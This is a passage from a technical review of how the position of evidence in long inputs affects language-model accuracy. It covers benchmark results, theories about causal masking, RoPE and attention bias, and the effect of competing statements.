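The same researchers also tested retrieval with almost no language, using the key-value task that *∞BENCH* later adopted. Their lists held 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every length and position. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT did worst when the right pair was in the middle. When the right pair was at the start of a 140-pair list, LongChat tended to write code for looking up the identifier instead of giving its partner. This lowered its score at that position, but it is not evidence that the model couldn't find the pair.

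Putting the question both before and after the list of key-value pairs made every model nearly perfect. With 300 pairs, the accuracy of the 16K version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 45.6% at its worst position to 100%. The causal mask may explain this, because the tokens of a pair can attend to the requested identifier only if it comes before them. The model therefore had components that could copy a value from any position in the list, so a lack of such components can't have caused its earlier failures.

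On the Wikipedia questions, the same change slightly raised accuracy when the right passage came first and slightly lowered it when the passage was elsewhere. Deciding whether a passage answers a question is harder than matching an identifier, so putting the question early may not be enough.

To compare types of model, Liu and colleagues also tested Flan-UL2, which has an encoder that lets each input token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. On inputs within the 2,048 tokens it was trained on, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions. On longer inputs, it too was less accurate when the fact was in the middle.

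Training a model to follow instructions did not create the curve. Before this training, MPT-30B's accuracy already varied by nearly 10 points between its best and worst positions, and afterwards the gap was about 4 points. The Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the fact was near either end of the context, but the 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate only when it was near the end.

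### Single facts in newer models

Two later tests found little or no position effect for single facts. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a report from Google, McKinnon (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a transcript of the television series *Friends*. He spread 20 invented exchanges evenly through the text, including one in which Monica says her favourite ice cream is honey lavender, and asked 26 questions about them. He ran the test at seven lengths, the longest filling 92% of the model's window of about a million tokens. With its reasoning mode off, Gemini answered all 26 questions correctly at every length.

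This is good evidence against a large dip in the middle, but it could have missed a small one. Only about nine of the questions concern the middle third of the transcript, and a model that failed one in ten such questions would still get all nine right 39% of the time. Testing at seven lengths makes such luck much less likely, but the tests reuse the same facts. The test was also easy in the same way as the original needle test, because the questions repeated words from the evidence and, as McKinnon notes, he included no competing or conflicting facts.

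In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reused the 20-passage design with newer models, different questions and four languages. They asked 500 questions per language and measured the gap between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
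| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's gap between its best and worst English scores is 2.1 points, about a tenth of GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 2023. Some of it may be chance, because the best of five scores is nearly always slightly above the worst even if position has no effect. The gap also doesn't show which position is worst, so even the larger gaps in the table don't necessarily reflect a U-shaped pattern.

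### Reasoning tasks in the middle of the input

Position had a much larger effect in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which moved the whole task rather than the evidence for an answer. The researchers placed a school-level maths problem either at the end of the input or in the middle. The rest of the input consisted of maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. They tested nine models on inputs of 8K, 32K and 64K tokens, with 50 problems per condition.

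The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of a 64K input. A dash marks an unreported condition.

| Model | Solved problems | Unsolved problems | Unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0 | −22 | −2 |
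| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2 | −34 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | – |

Three of the five models tested with unrelated prose were as accurate, to within two points, when the fact was in the middle as when it was at the end. This agrees with McKinnon's result, since nothing in his transcript closely resembled the invented facts either. But all nine models, including the four newer ones at the bottom of the table, lost accuracy when the surrounding text consisted of unsolved problems.

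The models often seem to have solved the wrong problem. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. For Qwen on 8K inputs with solved surrounding problems, every wrong answer to a target problem in the middle matched the answer to the last surrounding problem. Zhang, Huang and colleagues accept that, with unsolved surrounding problems, their result may reflect distraction by similar questions rather than a separate position effect.

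A control kept the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end. At 8K, this brought all nine models to within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. So the models could still solve the problem amid the other text. The control doesn't show that they used the middle copy, because a model that ignored it would get the same score.

Placing both copies of the task in the middle is more informative. With unsolved problems around the task, Kimi K2.5's accuracy rose from 40% to 92%, so it could find the task in the middle once the task stood out. Qwen, tested with solved problems, stayed at 4%. At 64K, even with a copy at the end, Qwen and GLM-4.7-FlashX scored 10 and 12 points below their normal accuracy for a task at the end.

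With 50 problems per condition, the smaller differences are unreliable. Only 6 of the 27 drops measured with solved problems passed the researchers' corrected significance test. When they drew a new random sample for DeepSeek-V3.2 among unsolved problems, its accuracy in the middle of the input rose from 76% to 90%. They also didn't test the start, so their results can't show a U-shaped pattern.

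In the maths tests, three of the four newer models ran with reasoning switched on, and they still lost between 18 and 54 points among unsolved problems at 64K. These results limit Li and colleagues' conclusion that position has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

### Facts in several places

Many questions need more than one passage. To say where a film's director was born, a model may have to find the director's name in one document and the birthplace in another. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, tested questions that required two, three or four documents out of 20. Two documents can occupy 190 pairs of positions and four can occupy 4,845 combinations, so the researchers tried only eight or nine arrangements for each type of question.

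Accuracy depended on how far the relevant documents were from each other as well as from the edges of the input. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B generally did better when the relevant documents were adjacent than when others separated them. Two documents at opposite ends of the input can therefore be badly placed, even though each is in a good position for a question that needs only one.

Asking these two models to reason step by step usually made them more accurate but did not remove the differences between positions. Shortening every document to a summary or a list of facts narrowed the accuracy gap between the middle and the edges but lowered overall accuracy, probably because the short versions left out information that the questions needed. The narrower gap may therefore reflect more failures at the edges, which would not be an improvement.

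*Needle Threading* (2024) found no such effect of spacing in Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model looked up as many as 25 keys in one input equally well whether they were close together or placed at random. Each lookup was independent, whereas in Baker and colleagues' questions the model may need the first document to know what to look for in the second. The studies also used different models, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

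### Inputs near the limit

The curve often changes shape when the input is close to the longest a model can handle. In *∞BENCH*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested four models on inputs of about 100,000 tokens or more and found no consistent pattern. GPT-4 was more accurate when the answer came early in the key-value task, but when it had to identify a speaker in a script, it was more accurate with late answers. Claude 2 was largely unaffected by position, while YaRN-Mistral and Kimi-Chat did best when the answer was near the end. Kimi-Chat's accuracy on the key-value task also dropped steeply when the answer was in the middle, but only because the researchers had cut the middle out of inputs that were too long, which removed the answer.

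They suggest that their results differ from Liu and colleagues' because they used different models and tasks, and inputs about eight times longer. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) links the position effect to how much of the context window the input fills. It reports that accuracy clearly dips for facts in the middle when the input fills up to half of the window. Beyond that, the advantage of facts at the start fades, and accuracy increasingly favours facts at the end.

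This fits YaRN-Mistral and Kimi-Chat, since the key-value inputs filled about 95% and 60% of their windows, respectively. It doesn't fit GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose 4K and 16K versions had almost identical accuracy curves even though the 20-passage inputs filled about 72% of the smaller window and 18% of the larger one. As on RULER, the stated window may be a poor guide to effective context length.

Diffusion language models provide a cleaner case because the length of their training inputs is known. These models start with a fully masked response and fill in its tokens over several steps, and every token can attend in both directions. In *Prefilling-dLLM*, Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Dream-7B, which they describe as trained on inputs of 2K tokens. It answered perfectly at all ten positions up to 4K. At 8K, 16K and 32K, accuracy rose as the evidence got closer to the response, so it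 was lowest at the start of the input rather than in the middle. They used only 30 samples per position, but the difference between 4K and 32K was large.

Dream could still use early evidence when it did not have to attend across the whole input. Xiong and colleagues split the input into chunks, numbered the positions in each chunk from zero, and let the model attend only to the chunks that seemed most relevant. With 1,024-token chunks, accuracy was about 92% at both 16K and 32K tokens. Flan-UL2 had shown a similar limit in 2023. Its accuracy was stable up to its training length and varied with position beyond it, although its curve was U-shaped, with accuracy lowest in the middle.

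### Where the curve remains

The full U-shaped accuracy curve still appears in smaller open transformers, even with short inputs. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) used Liu and colleagues' ten-passage inputs, which are only about 1,500 tokens long. A transformer with 2.8 billion parameters was 5 points more accurate when the fact was at the start than when it was in the middle, and 7.5 points more accurate when it was at the end. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also did better with the fact at the start than in the middle. Two Mamba models, which carry earlier text forward in a running state instead of using attention, had an advantage only when the fact was at the end.

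The size of the effect depends on the prompt as well as the model. In a smaller sample of 200 questions, another prompt template reduced the transformer's advantage for facts at the start from 7 points to 0.5. A Mamba model that had shown no such advantage gained one of 10 points when the question was repeated before and after the passages. Behera and colleagues call their results exploratory, but prompt effects this large make it risky to compare curves from studies that used different templates.

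The type of task can reverse the curve. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy on tasks about single words and paragraphs was lowest in the middle of the document, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence. The researchers think the models relied on shared words and simple connectors in the middle, so the peak is not evidence that they understood that part of the document better.

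For large current models, the evidence supports a narrower claim than "lost in the middle". On English questions about one passage among 20, accuracy now barely depends on the passage's position. Gemini 2.5 Flash found unique, literally worded facts at every depth of a nearly full context window. Accuracy still drops sharply for a task in the middle of a series of similar tasks, even at 8K tokens, but without measurements at the start, the shape of that curve is unknown. A position effect would be most likely to survive in inputs of several hundred thousand tokens full of similar passages, but none of these studies tested a leading model at every depth of such an input.

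Developers' own results do little to fill this gap. In May 2026, Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked the official material for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. None of the main results tables included the needle test, RULER or any of five other long-context benchmarks.

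## Why the middle of the input is disadvantaged

The U-shaped accuracy curve combines an advantage for facts near the start of the input with an advantage for facts near the end, and the two may have different causes. Researchers have attributed the curve to the transformer architecture, the kinds of recall that training rewards, the way rotary position embedding (RoPE) treats distant tokens, and attention that favours the first and last passages regardless of content. Some of these explanations account for only one of the two advantages. All of them also have to be consistent with the finding that large current models show almost no curve for single facts.

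### Repeated averaging before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, looks for the curve in untrained networks. In a model with random weights, no key matches a query better than any other, so all attention scores are close to zero and the softmax spreads attention evenly. The causal mask lets position $i$ attend to $i$ tokens, and each gets a weight of about $1/i$. Each attention layer therefore averages all positions up to and including the current one.

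An input of four tokens, A to D, is enough to show what follows from this. Without the residual stream, two layers of averaging give:

| Position | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | (A + B) / 2 | 0.75 A + 0.25 B |
| 3 | (A + B + C) / 3 | 0.61 A + 0.28 B + 0.11 C |
| 4 | (A + B + C + D) / 4 | 0.52 A + 0.27 B + 0.15 C + 0.06 D |

The bottom right entry is the average of the four entries in the middle column. A appears in all four, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so its share is a quarter of their sum, or 0.52. D appears in only one, with a weight of 1/4, so its share is 0.06. A has the larger share because every later position had already averaged it in, even though it is no more relevant than D.

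More layers strengthen the effect. For a long input, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token that stands a fraction $x$ of the way through, after $H$ layers:

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, every token has the same influence, 1. With two layers, the influence is 2.3 for a token 10% of the way through the input, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%. With 24 layers, it is about $10^{-26}$ at the midpoint, and nearly all of it has moved to the start. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) had already reported that causal masking favours early tokens more strongly as layers are added. In real transformers, residual connections prevent the first token from having all the influence.

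A residual connection keeps part of each position's own vector at every layer. Suppose each layer mixes the old vector and the average in equal parts. If $M$ stands for one round of averaging and $I$ for leaving the vectors unchanged, two layers give

$$\left(\tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 M\right)^2 = \tfrac14 I + \tfrac12 M + \tfrac14 M^2$$

The last position then receives these shares of the four tokens:

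| Route to the last position | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Averaged once | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Averaged twice | 0.130 | 0.068 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |

The totals are high at both ends, but the residual route raises only the last token's share. C, the token just before it, has the smallest share. For longer inputs, Chowdhury's formula for networks with residual connections also has influence falling from the first token to the second-to-last, then jumping at the last. In a real prompt, the last token usually belongs to the question or the formatting around it, so the averaging model alone can't explain why models use a passage at the end of the documents better than one in the middle.

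### Influence in real networks

Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, with random weights in place of the trained ones. He measured how much a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens altered the output at the last position. The results had a rank correlation of 0.99 with his prediction. Removing RoPE made practically no difference, because rotating a random vector only produces another random vector. Two untrained GPT-2 models, which encode position differently, had the same kind of curve.

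He then measured the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B on 200 texts. The most influential token was about 100 times as influential as the least influential one before training, and about 1,000 times after. Training also spread the last token's advantage back over the final 10–15% of the input, which is the part of the curve that the averaging model lacks. Sharp peaks appeared at the boundaries between documents.

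Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, propose another source for the advantage of late tokens. They let the mix of a token's old vector and the attention output vary from layer to layer, and prove that the causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens, while stronger residual connections shift it towards late ones. Any position encoding that favours recent tokens also shifts influence towards late ones. One example is ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, their predictions differed from the measured influence by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a model with attention alone. Chowdhury objects that they took the mix from trained models, so their fit can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of training.

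The causal mask and residual connections do not guarantee the curve. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, show that the mask can amplify early tokens, and that residual connections can preserve an advantage for late tokens if the last layer already has one. Whether these effects produce a U-shape depends on the weights, the data and how the model reads out its answer. These mathematical results, illustrated with small simulations, contradict Chowdhury's conclusion that the curve is a "structural inevitability" of deep transformers.

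### Influence and accuracy

A network can have a strongly U-shaped influence curve before training without having a U-shaped accuracy curve afterward. The averaging model assumes that attention ignores content, but much of the purpose of training is to make attention depend on content. In a 2,000-token input, uniform attention gives each token a weight of 0.0005. If a trained head scores one token 10 points above the others, that token's weight rises to 0.92. The head can then copy the fact to the last position in one step from anywhere in the input, so repeated averaging doesn't dilute it. Chowdhury's derivation omits this route because it contributes almost nothing when the weights are random.

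Influence also differs from accuracy, because it measures how far the output moves when an input token changes slightly, while accuracy depends only on whether the right answer gets the highest score. A fact in the middle could have a hundredth of the influence of one at the start and still be enough to decide the answer. Chowdhury says his measure is not a direct measure of retrieval accuracy, and he did not test whether his trained model was worse at retrieving facts from the middle.

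Results from large open models suggest that the starting disadvantage can be overcome. In Li and colleagues' tests, position barely affected the accuracy of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 on English questions, although both models also generate text from left to right. A trained model with an even accuracy curve refutes the claim that the architecture makes an uneven curve unavoidable, but refuting the averaging theory would require an untrained left-to-right network with an even influence curve.

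The architecture could still matter by slowing learning. Chowdhury argues that the training signal for attending to the middle is weakened by the same factor as the middle's influence. When he trained the network for 100 steps, the middle did not catch up with the ends, but 100 steps is a small fraction of normal training. If he is right, training with more facts in the middle should reduce the disadvantage, but he leaves that experiment to others.

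### What training asks a model to recall

People who memorise a list of words also tend to remember the beginning and the end best. Psychologists have explained this as a sensible response to what memory is used for. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) test whether this explanation also holds for language models. They trained two GPT-2 models and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from random weights on lists of 64 nouns, using two tasks from memory research.

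In free recall, the model has to return the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally. In running span, it has to return only the last one to seven words, so it needs the last word in every trial and the seventh word from the end in only one trial out of seven.

After training on free recall alone, all the models were almost perfect at every position. They favored the start of the list only in the order of their answers, which usually began with the first words. Training on running span produced better recall towards the end of the list. When the researchers trained the models on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models' accuracy on the full list became U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but now tended to begin its answers from either end of the list.

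The GPT-2 architecture thus produced an almost flat accuracy curve with one set of training tasks and a U-shaped one with another, which is direct evidence that architecture alone does not determine the curve's shape. A second experiment gave similar results. The models saw a list of symbols, then a short stretch of that list followed by blanks to fill in. Accuracy was close to its maximum when the stretches came from anywhere in the list or when they came mostly from near its end, but the curve became U-shaped when training combined these two ways of choosing stretches.

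Salvatore and colleagues think architecture helps explain why a model trained on a task that treats all positions equally would still start from the beginning. They trained a recurrent network, which reads from left to right, and T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, on free recall. The recurrent network began with the first word and recalled the early words best, while T5 was about equally likely to begin anywhere. Their explanation therefore depends on both left-to-right processing and the training task.

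The researchers also tested the role of attention sinks by disrupting attention in every layer where the first token took more than 0.8 of a head's attention. Free recall worsened, most of all at the first word, but running span did not change significantly. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shaped curve. This suggests that a sink can do more than absorb unused attention, but disrupting whole layers may have removed other functions too.

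The main weakness of this account is that the experiments used lists of nouns rather than ordinary text. They show that a mixture of recall tasks can create the curve, but not that commercial models' training text contains such a mixture. If developers changed how often a model's training text requires facts from each depth and the curve stayed the same, that would be evidence against the account. The mixture also can't be the whole explanation, since the larger Llama model did the same tasks with almost no loss in the middle.

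### RoPE and distance

Once one of RoPE's rotating pairs has made a full turn, its contribution to the attention score no longer changes consistently with distance and tends to average out across neighbouring tokens. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reports that in a model with 64 pairs and a base of 10 million, about 53 pairs are still in their first turn at a distance of 100 tokens, but only about 30 are at 32K tokens. The model therefore has fewer pairs for matching a distant fact.

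This could help explain why models retrieve facts near the question better, but it can't explain the advantage of the start. The first passage is farthest from a question at the end of the input, so a steady decline with distance would make it the worst position. Barbero and colleagues found that RoPE causes no general decline with distance, which also counts against this explanation. The curve doesn't depend on RoPE either, because the GPT-2 models in Salvatore and colleagues' experiments showed the same curve without RoPE.

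In a variant of the explanation, attention oscillates with distance rather than declining. Each pair's contribution rises and falls as the pair rotates, so attention can be weak at particular distances, and a fact at one of them is easy to miss. These weak spots move when the base changes, so they could produce dips at many depths and would fall in the middle only by coincidence.

If RoPE contributes to the curve, changing it should flatten the curve. In *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide every token's position by a factor between 1 and 2, which makes distant tokens appear closer, and choose a different factor for each layer. They searched for the factors that gave the best accuracy on 200 sample questions and tested them on 500 others. The table shows accuracy by the depth of the passage containing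 the answer, which was one of 10 passages for Vicuna and StableBeluga (both open chat models) and one of 20 for Qwen2.5.

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 70.4 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 60.4 | 15.0 |
| with layer scaling | 71.4 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 10.4 |
| StableBeluga-7B | 67.8 | 59.2 | 59.6 | 59.4 | 68.2 | 9.0 |
| with layer scaling | 68.8 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
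| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 | 10.8 |
| with layer scaling | 69.6 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 6.6 |

For Vicuna and Qwen2.5, scaling raised accuracy in the middle by more than six points and narrowed the gap between positions by about a third. It hardly changed StableBeluga's curve on these questions, but it raised that model's accuracy at 60% depth from 16.6% to 56.2% on exact lookup in a list of key-value pairs. Accuracy still varied with position in every model.

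Distance alone does not explain these gains. When Lv and colleagues used one average factor for all layers, which also brings every token closer, Qwen2.5's mean accuracy stayed at 63.0%, while layer-specific factors raised it to 66.4%. In Vicuna, the single factor raised accuracy in the middle from 55.4% to 58.8% but lowered it at the end from 60.4% to 56.2%. The search selected factors only for accuracy, so it may have found settings that help for reasons unrelated to distance.

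The query-guided method changes positions only where this seems useful for the question. It runs the model once to find the sentences that a few selected attention heads attend to most. In a second run, the position increases by less than one per token across the irrelevant text between those sentences and the question, but only for the fast-rotating pairs. This makes these sentences appear closer to the question without moving any text.

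The researchers also ran the method with the correct sentences marked in advance, to separate the effect of distance from errors in finding the evidence. On NoLiMa, where the question and the evidence share few words, Qwen2.5-7B improved by 17.6 to 21.2 points at every length from 4K to 32K. On one of RULER's question-answering tasks, it improved by only 2 points on average, although the gain at 64K was 8 points. Most of its errors on that task must have been caused by something other than distance.

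Even the large NoLiMa gains do not clearly show a decline with distance, because the method gives many irrelevant tokens almost the same position. This blurs their order, and the researchers suspect that it makes them less distracting. When they left RoPE unchanged and reordered the text so that the most relevant chunk came last, the model's average NoLiMa score rose from 28.5% to 39.9%. This is more direct evidence that position matters, but it does not show why, since every explanation of the advantage of the end predicts that evidence near the question is easier to use.

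### Attention that ignores content

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, examined what happens inside a model when it misses a fact in the middle of its input. They gave a version of Vicuna questions with 20 passages, as Liu and colleagues had done, and studied its wrong answers when the passage containing the answer was tenth. These wrong answers tended to resemble the first passage, even after the researchers shuffled the passages, so the cause was not that the first passage happened to be the most relevant.

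Attention, averaged over all layers and heads, was also highest for passages at the start and end, whatever they contained. In 74% of 712 wrong answers, the passage most similar to the answer was in the half of the passages that received the most attention. But the tenth passage got noticeably more attention when it contained the answer than when it did not, so the model had not missed the right passage altogether.

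The researchers therefore treat the attention a passage receives as the sum of its relevance and a bonus for its position. They measure the bonus by putting a meaningless dummy passage in the same position, then subtract the dummy's attention from the real passage's. In an invented example, the passages in positions 1, 10 and 20 receive 9, 5 and 6 units of attention, and a dummy in those positions receives 8, 2 and 5. Subtracting leaves 1, 3 and 1, so the tenth passage ranks first even though it had the lowest raw attention.

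When the right passage was in the middle of 20, it was among the three that received the most raw attention from Vicuna in 21% of cases, compared with 15% for picking three at random. After the correction, it was in the top three in 68% of cases, compared with 40% when the model was asked directly whether each passage was relevant. The model's attention therefore contained the information needed to find the passage, but the effect of position obscured it.

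High attention on a passage doesn't prove that the model uses it, so it is more important to test whether correcting attention changes the answers. Applying the correction while the model was answering raised accuracy by up to 15 points, which suggests that uneven attention is a cause of the errors rather than a side effect.

Correcting attention is not always enough, however. In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could reduce the number of rounds needed in an older method called attention sorting. That method measures the attention each document gets, moves the most attended documents to the end of the input, and repeats this up to five times. If repetition is needed only because position distorts the first measurement, one round with corrected attention should work as well as five. They tested this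 on inputs of about 28,000 tokens with a single relevant document.

| Method | Llama 2 7B 32K (%) | YaRN-Llama 2 7B 64K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One round | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One round, corrected attention | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five rounds | 95.5 | 70.7 |

In the first model, a single uncorrected round already put the relevant document almost at the end, leaving little to correct. In the second, which strongly favours the end of the input, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five. That figure may be too high, because the settings were tuned on the questions used for the final scores. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. The human authors say they checked that the results came from code that was actually run.

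The experiment shows that this particular correction cannot replace repeated sorting in a model with a strong preference for the end, but position could still cause the remaining errors. Tang and colleagues estimated the effect of position from the other documents in the same prompt, and a poor estimate would leave part of that effect uncorrected. Repeated sorting could also overcome the same bias gradually, because each round moves the relevant document a little closer to the end, where it gets more attention in the next round.

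### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different stages. The causal mask and residual connections determine how much influence each position has before training. Training can then strengthen or reduce these differences, depending on what it rewards, and the position encoding affects how easily a head can match a distant key. Uneven attention in the finished model may result from any of these, so we can't infer the cause from the success of Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues' correction.

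The explanations conflict only when someone claims that one cause is sufficient. RoPE can't be the whole cause, because it doesn't explain the advantage of the start and the curve exists without it. Chowdhury is right that the curve does not originate in RoPE, and he concludes that changing RoPE only treats a symptom, but Lv and colleagues' results show that such changes can still help. The evidence favours left-to-right processing combined with training as the cause of the start's advantage. The advantage of the end probably comes from training and from position encodings that favour recent text, because the residual route in the averaging model helps only the last token. None of these studies trained a full-sized language model on ordinary text with and without each suspected cause, which would be the most direct way to compare the causes.

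Position alone also does not explain some of the largest drops in accuracy. In the maths tests by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, moving the problem to the middle of the input severely reduced MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy when the surrounding text was unsolved problems, but did not reduce it when the surrounding text was unrelated prose. The attention mask, position encoding and training were the same in both cases.

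## Input length and competing statements as causes of failure

A longer input contains more tokens and usually more competing statements that resemble the evidence, so either could explain why accuracy falls as inputs grow. If length is the cause, any cut to the input should help, but if competing statements are, a cut helps only if it removes them.

### Context rot

The common name for this decline, context rot, comes from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a company report that tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one test, the needle was a college classmate's best writing tip, to write every week. The researchers added competing statements, such as a professor's tip to write every day. One such statement lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length. When they failed, GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while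 Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that the text contained no answer.

Accuracy also fell with length when no competing statements were added, and it fell faster when the needle's wording was less like the question's. Chroma attributes the drop to length because the needle and the question stayed the same. But the researchers had written the needles to fit a common theme of the haystack, writing advice, so each extra essay could add more text on that theme. They checked that no passage in the haystack answered the question, but this doesn't rule out passages that resemble the needle.

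Other results in the report suggest that the haystack's text also affected retrieval. All 18 models did better when the haystack's sentences were shuffled than when the essays were intact. In a haystack of essays, needles about writing were harder to find than needles about research papers, but the needle's topic made little difference in a haystack of papers. The report does not explain what causes these effects.

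### Softmax dilution

Attention weights sum to 1, so both neutral text and competing statements can take attention from the evidence. Suppose a head gives the evidence, here a single token, a score of 10:

| Other tokens in the input | Attention left on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 999 tokens scored 0 | 96% |
| 99,999 tokens scored 0 | 18% |
| 989 tokens scored 0 and 10 scored 9 | 21% |

Ten strong competitors in a short input draw almost as much attention away from the correct statement as 99,000 extra neutral tokens would. Each competitor takes as much attention as $e^9$, or about 8,100, neutral tokens, which have a score of 0.

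A head can more easily keep its attention on the evidence among neutral text than among competing statements. If training makes all its scores 1.5 times as large, the evidence scores 15, the competitors 13.5 and the neutral tokens still 0. The evidence then keeps 97% of the attention among 99,999 neutral tokens but only 31% against the ten competitors. By this arithmetic, length alone can cause failures, but only in heads whose scores don't clearly separate the evidence from neutral text.

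### The highest-scoring competitor

Adding competitors also makes it more likely that one outscores the evidence by chance. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on accuracy from this effect in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They assume that the evidence's score never exceeds some value $\gamma$, and that the scores of $N$ competitors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. They also assume that the model does no better than a base accuracy $a_0$ when the evidence gets less than a certain share of the attention.

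If that share is one half, a single competitor with a score above $\gamma$ is enough to push the evidence below it. Accuracy can exceed the base rate only if all $N$ competitors stay below $\gamma$, so

$$\text{accuracy} \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\,\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)^N$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 3$, one competitor stays below $\gamma$ 99.87% of the time. A hundred of them all do so 87% of the time, a thousand 26% of the time, and ten thousand almost never.

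To keep this probability at 90%, $\gamma$ must be about 3.7 for a thousand competitors and 5.2 for a million. The required margin grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so going from a thousand competitors to a million raises it by only 40%. This margin is a minimum, because the limit depends only on the highest-scoring competitor. With a thousand competitors and a margin of 3.7, the evidence would receive only about 2% of the attention because of the competitors' combined weight. It would need a score of about 7.4 to receive half.

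Real attention scores don't meet the assumptions. Ghaffari and colleagues measured how strongly Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B attended to each of 20, 50 or 100 distracting sentences. The scores in Gemma were not normally distributed, and with 100 sentences they were not independent in either model. The average highest score in Llama was still within 7% of $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, but in Gemma it was 49% above that value with 50 sentences. Gemma also found the fact in all 30 trials. The argument is useful mainly because $N$ counts the competitors that could plausibly outscore the evidence, and these may be a small fraction of the input tokens.

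### Competitors at a fixed length

Researchers can test for competition separately from length by keeping the input length constant and changing only what fills it. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) did this in *The First Drop of Ink*, using 128K-token inputs and questions from four question-answering datasets. One passage contained the answer, and the rest were a mixture of weak filler (either a repeated sentence or random Wikipedia passages) and hard passages found by a keyword search for the question. They used GPT-4o mini to remove any hard passage that contained the answer.

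In most combinations of model and dataset, the first hard passages did much more damage than later ones. When Qwen2.5-7B answered one set of questions with the repeated sentence as filler, 58% of its total loss came from making the first 10% of the filler hard. The softmax predicts this pattern. If a share $p$ of the filler competes strongly, then, leaving aside the question's own tokens, the attention on the evidence is

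$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b}$$

where $a$ is the filler's total weight relative to the evidence if all of it is weak, and $b$ is the same quantity if all of it is hard. In the example with 999 other tokens, the evidence has 96% of the attention at $p = 0$, 21% at 1%, 2.6% at 10% and 0.3% at 100%. After the first ten competitors there is little attention left to lose.

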